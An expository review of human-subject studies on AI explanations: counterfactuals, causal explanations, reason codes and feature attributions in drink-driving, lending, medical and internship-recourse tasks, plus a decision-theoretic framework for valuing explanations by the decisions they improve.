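Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) ran an early test of prediction in *Features of Explainability*. They asked 127 people to try out SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app applied a standard formula to five features. Gender and stomach fullness are categorical, meaning they take one of a few separate values. Units of alcohol, body weight and drinking time are continuous.

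Participants first judged 40 cases. After each one, they saw the correct answer and a statement that varied by group. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases with no feedback or explanations.

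| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half the people in the cases were over the limit, so random guessing would have been about 50% accurate. Participants given counterfactuals were less than five percentage points more accurate than the control group, and this was the only statistically reliable difference in accuracy between the groups. The improvement didn't fade noticeably once the explanations stopped.

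People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more, although they were not reliably better at predicting its answers. The causal explanations may have annoyed people by repeating a number that was already on the screen. A counterfactual adds a second number, so its small advantage in accuracy may come from the extra information rather than the "if only" form.

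Between the two phases, participants improved on cases about gender and stomach fullness, but not on cases about the continuous features. The improvement did not depend on which statements people had seen, so it seems to have come from practice. Warren and colleagues suggest that a borrower may find it easier to understand that a credit score must go from bad to good than from 3.4 to 4.6, though their experiment didn't test this directly. The number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature, since drinking time had 60 different values in the study and gender had two.

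VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), found a much larger effect when they compared ordinary counterfactuals, which describe a single point, with ones that describe a range. A point might be A's present application with a debt of 20. A range might be any application with an income of at least 54, a debt of at most 20 and a loan of at most 40, from someone no older than 65. The made-up lender would approve every application in that range. Ranges partly solve the problem that, with a black box, A can't assume that slightly different figures would get the same decision.

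The 252 participants played the part of refused loan applicants and answered 12 questions about which change would most likely lead to approval, what the model would decide about a new application, and which feature of an approved application could most easily cause a refusal if it changed slightly. People shown ranges answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people shown single points. They were also more satisfied and felt that they understood more. The format of the explanation (a table, a sentence or a set of number lines) made no clear difference to understanding, but people shown number lines finished in about six minutes and people shown sentences in about eight.

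Some of this advantage comes from the test's design. Participants given ranges could often find the answer by checking whether the new figures fell inside them, and 59 of 127 described doing so. Of the 125 given single points, 45 described judging by how close the new application was to the point, which is unreliable because the decision boundary may lie between the two. Participants also had the explanation in front of them throughout, so the study measured how well they could read it. The second phase of the SafeLimit experiment tested what people had learned.

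Many participants could see what to change but did not trust the advice without a reason for it. In their written comments, 69 of the 252 were confused about why particular values would lead to approval, for instance when approval required asking for a larger loan. A few suspected that the lender was "predatory".

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predict a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). There were four kinds:

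- Feature importance was a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall.
- A decision surface was a chart of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary.
- A counterfactual described a change that would give a low-risk prediction, such as a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30.
- The model itself was either an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two claims as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first claim but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For counterfactuals, the second claim was about how important the listed measurements were.

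On the first kind of claim, 85% of people were right about the decision surface, 68% about feature importance, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model. They did much worse on the second kind. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, which is not much better than guessing among three answers.

Most people who saw a counterfactual about glucose and BMI therefore thought they could judge a claim about importance without having evidence for or against it. Barocas and colleagues had worried about this kind of mistake, and applicant G could easily make it after hearing only about a small debt.

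Confidence was a poor guide to these mistakes. People who were right were more confident than people who were wrong on claims that the explanation settled, but less confident on claims that went beyond it. VanNostrand and colleagues had found that confident participants tended to be more accurate, but the researchers asked what the model would do and did not offer "cannot infer" as an answer.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to misinterpret. Their results only partly support this, because people found the model itself about as hard to understand as counterfactuals but over-interpreted it more. Outside knowledge may also explain some of the errors. Someone who answered "true" to the claim that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk of diabetes may have relied on what they already knew about diabetes rather than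 misread the bar chart. For a lender the result would be much the same, since applicants also bring their own beliefs about what banks want.

### Planning how to get a better decision

Predicting a model's decision is a different task from getting a better decision from it. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos ran three experiments in which people recruited online acted as career counsellors and advised college students whom a model had rejected for an internship.

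Each student's résumé showed a rating of zero to five stars for each of four skills. Each course added one star, and a student could take up to four courses over three semesters. The students were struggling to pay rent, so participants had to choose courses that would get them accepted as early as possible. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing for a failed plan.

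The model gave the four skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which participants never saw. It also had no information about the college's timetable, and the explanations took no account of it. Suppose a student is 2 points short of acceptance, and the college teaches one course per semester in each skill, except that it doesn't teach the most important skill in the first semester. Two plans would work:

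| Plan | Points gained | Semesters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two courses in the most important skill, one in the second | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 | 3 |
| One course in the most important skill, two in the second, one in the third | 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.1 | 2 |

The closest counterfactual is the first plan, because it needs fewer stars. The student needs the second.

In each experiment, participants received two kinds of explanation as feedback from the hiring manager. One was always a list of reason codes, which gave the three most important skills in order. The other was a single counterfactual in the first experiment, feature attributions in the second and two counterfactuals in the third. The attributions appeared as a bar chart of the weights without the numbers.

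The researchers also varied the timetable. A student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters with a good timetable but needed three with a bad one, although a different two-semester plan existed. The third experiment added a mixed timetable, which let a student follow one of the two counterfactuals in two semesters but not the other. By convention, an effect size of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

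| Compared with reason codes | Measure | Result | Reason codes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 people) | Plans accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% | 0.06, not significant |
| | Semesters, good timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 | 0.38 |
| | Semesters, bad timetable | 2.90 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| Feature attributions (100 people) | Plans accepted | 81.0% | 79.2% | 0.13, not significant |
| | Semesters, good timetable | 2.09 | 2.06 | 0.08, not significant |
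| | Semesters, bad timetable | 2.62 | 2.52 | 0.27 |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | Plans accepted | 88.1% | 72.3% | 0.51 |
| | Semesters, good timetable | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0.10, not significant |
| | Semesters, mixed timetable | 2.13 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| | Semesters, bad timetable | 2.95 | 2.36 | 0.75 |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted than reason codes would, because a counterfactual describes a plan that is certain to work. They had some evidence from Celar and Byrne (2023), who used the same kind of task as the SafeLimit study and found that counterfactuals improved people's own decisions more than causal explanations did. But reason codes worked just as well, and with a bad timetable they also led to faster plans. Every successful plan took two or three semesters. With a bad timetable, about nine in ten of the successful plans made with counterfactuals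 took three (an average of 2.90 semesters), compared with about half of those made with reason codes.

The participants' comments help to explain this. Most people who saw a counterfactual simply followed it. Most of those who saw reason codes started with the top skill and moved down the list when the timetable got in the way. This group also mentioned time more often.

Attributions contain everything in the list of reason codes and also show how much more one skill matters than another. The extra information didn't help, and with a bad timetable it made plans slightly slower. One participant took two courses in the top skill because it looked "almost double the importance of the others". The slowdown was significant only among people who said they enjoy thinking hard, perhaps because they paid more attention to the bars.

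Participants got many more students accepted with two counterfactuals than with reason codes. The counterfactuals also led to faster plans with the mixed timetable, because participants could choose the one that fitted. With the bad timetable, neither counterfactual fitted, but participants followed one anyway.

The averages for speed include only successful plans, so hasty plans that failed do not count against reason codes. A rough calculation for 100 students with a bad timetable includes the failures, assuming that the overall acceptance rates from the third experiment also apply to this timetable. With two counterfactuals, 88 students would be accepted, only 4 of them within two semesters, and 12 would be rejected again. With reason codes, 72 would be accepted, 46 of them within two semesters, and 28 would be rejected again.

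In each of the three experiments, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes (74%, 76% and 75%), even when it had led to slower plans. They liked the exact numbers in counterfactuals and found them easier to use. One participant who preferred reason codes wrote that the codes felt "more like advice" and left more choice.

The reason codes in these experiments were probably more useful for planning than the ones lenders send. They ranked skills by the model's weights, which are the same for everyone, so even a student with four stars in the most important skill would see it at the top of the list. The methods suggested by US regulators instead rank factors by how far the applicant fell below other people. That ranking gives more information about the applicant but less about which change would raise the score most.

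The participants were also planning for invented students, not themselves, and the model was very simple. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that any advantage of reason codes may not carry over to real applications. They argue that the failure of counterfactuals is still informative, because real people have many more circumstances that a model has no data on. This is convincing as a warning. If A's debt carries a large penalty for early repayment, advising A to owe 20 less could be as unhelpful as advising a student to take a course that the college doesn't teach until the summer.

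### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

Upadhyay and colleagues judged explanations by what people achieved with them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this idea into a general method. They start from a decision problem, which consists of an unknown fact about the world, the actions a person can take, and a payoff for each combination of the two. They then imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each piece of information goes with each fact and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. R stands for the average payoff of this agent, given certain information. They define three quantities:

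| Quantity | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(features) − R(no information about the case) | The most that anyone could gain from reading the case well |
| Human-complementary value | R(features) − R(people's unaided decisions) | How much of that gain people's own decisions leave untapped |
| Behavioural value | People's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it | How much the explanation actually helps people |

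A researcher can calculate the first before anyone sees an explanation. If it is close to zero, reading the case well hardly matters, and the researcher has little reason to expect any explanation to help.

Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor who uses a chest X-ray and a model's prediction to decide whether a patient needs an invasive biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and 0.5 for no biopsy, so the doctor should order a biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 50%. Using hospital records, they estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal agent would get without the patient's information. It was therefore possible for explanations to improve the doctor's decisions to some extent.

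The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the human decisions had captured almost none of the available gain. However, the researchers produced these decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, not by recording real decisions about biopsies. They also tested LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar case, one with the same prediction and one with a different one. None of these added much to the human decisions by itself. For an explanation to add more, a doctor would have to use it to get more information from the X-ray. No doctors took part, so the example doesn't measure behavioural value.

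They did calculate behavioural values for two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit seems to have depended little on the model's reasons. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations changed their accuracy by two points at most, sometimes for the worse. People's own judgements already contained nearly everything the explanations could have added.

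This is consistent with a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Guo and colleagues cite it and report that adding an explanation did not significantly improve people's decisions. They say it covers 370 studies, but 370 appears to be the number of effects it combined, from just over 100 experiments. An average effect close to zero could also mean that explanations help in some tasks and not in others, as in the two experiments on reviews.

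The people in these experiments make decisions with a model's help, so the results may not hold for people affected by such decisions. Upadhyay and colleagues note that people in a study by Lee and Chew (2023) were less likely to follow a medical AI's wrong advice when shown counterfactuals than when shown feature-based explanations. In Upadhyay and colleagues' own experiments, people followed counterfactuals too closely.

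#### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Guo and colleagues also proved a result that seems to make explanations pointless:

> R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one set of information from another without knowing the unknown fact, the first set cannot be worth more than the second in any decision. A program calculates the explanation from the features and the prediction by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the features and the prediction can produce the explanation too. Anyone who has all three can ignore the explanation and be left with the other two. The two sets are therefore worth the same.

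Guo and colleagues allow that explanations may still be useful. Real people can't extract everything from an X-ray, and an explanation may make it easier to find what matters. The proof shows that, in decisions of this kind, explanations can help only because people fall short of the ideal.

It does not cover applicant A, even if A reasons perfectly. The doctor doesn't know which disease the patient has, whereas A doesn't know how the lender's model will respond to a change. Suppose A knows that the lender uses either the made-up lender's rule or the same rule with the weights for debt and loan size swapped, and that the two are equally likely. A can pay off 20 or ask for 20 less, but not both.

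| A's application | Score if debt counts more | Score if loan size counts more |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 54 − 20 − 4 − 20 = 10, refusal | 54 − 4 − 20 − 20 = 10, refusal |
| With 20 less debt | 54 − 10 − 4 − 20 = 20, approval | 54 − 2 − 20 − 20 = 12, refusal |
| With a loan 20 smaller | 54 − 20 − 2 − 20 = 12, refusal | 54 − 4 − 10 − 20 = 20, approval |

A's features and the refusal are the same under both rules, so even the most intelligent applicant would have only a 50% chance of choosing the right change. If the lender says that A would get the loan with 20 less debt, the chance rises to 100%. The proof fails here because A can't work out the explanation from the features and the prediction. The lender produced it by running a model that A doesn't know. For the same reason, the theoretic value is no longer an upper limit. It would be zero, because A can't tell from the features which rule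 the lender uses, yet the explanation doubles A's chance of success.

Guo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent knows nothing about how features and predictions relate to the unknown fact. They argue that such a person has no basis for judging an explanation and can benefit only if it directly contains information about that fact. A counterfactual contains such information for A, because A needs to know what the lender would decide.

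An auditor may be in A's position too. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the task was to work out whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations described features that were active inside the model as it produced a text. Three such features gave an ideal agent nearly all the useful information, but a second language model, playing the auditor, used little of it. Its accuracy improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five.

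#### Choosing the payoff

Their method also clarifies the trade-off in the third internship experiment, because it requires researchers to state how much each result is worth. Suppose that acceptance after two semesters is worth 1, acceptance after three is worth *w*, and another rejection is worth nothing. For 100 students with a bad timetable, the rough figures above give these totals:

> Reason codes: 46 + 26*w*
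>
> Two counterfactuals: 4 + 84*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is about 0.72. The experiment paid a fifth as much in bonuses for a three-semester plan as for a two-semester plan, so *w* was 0.2 and reason codes were clearly better. For a student who could easily wait, *w* might be 0.9, and two counterfactuals would be better.

Upadhyay and colleagues had no group that planned without an explanation, so their results can show how the explanations rank for a given payoff, but not how much any of them helped.
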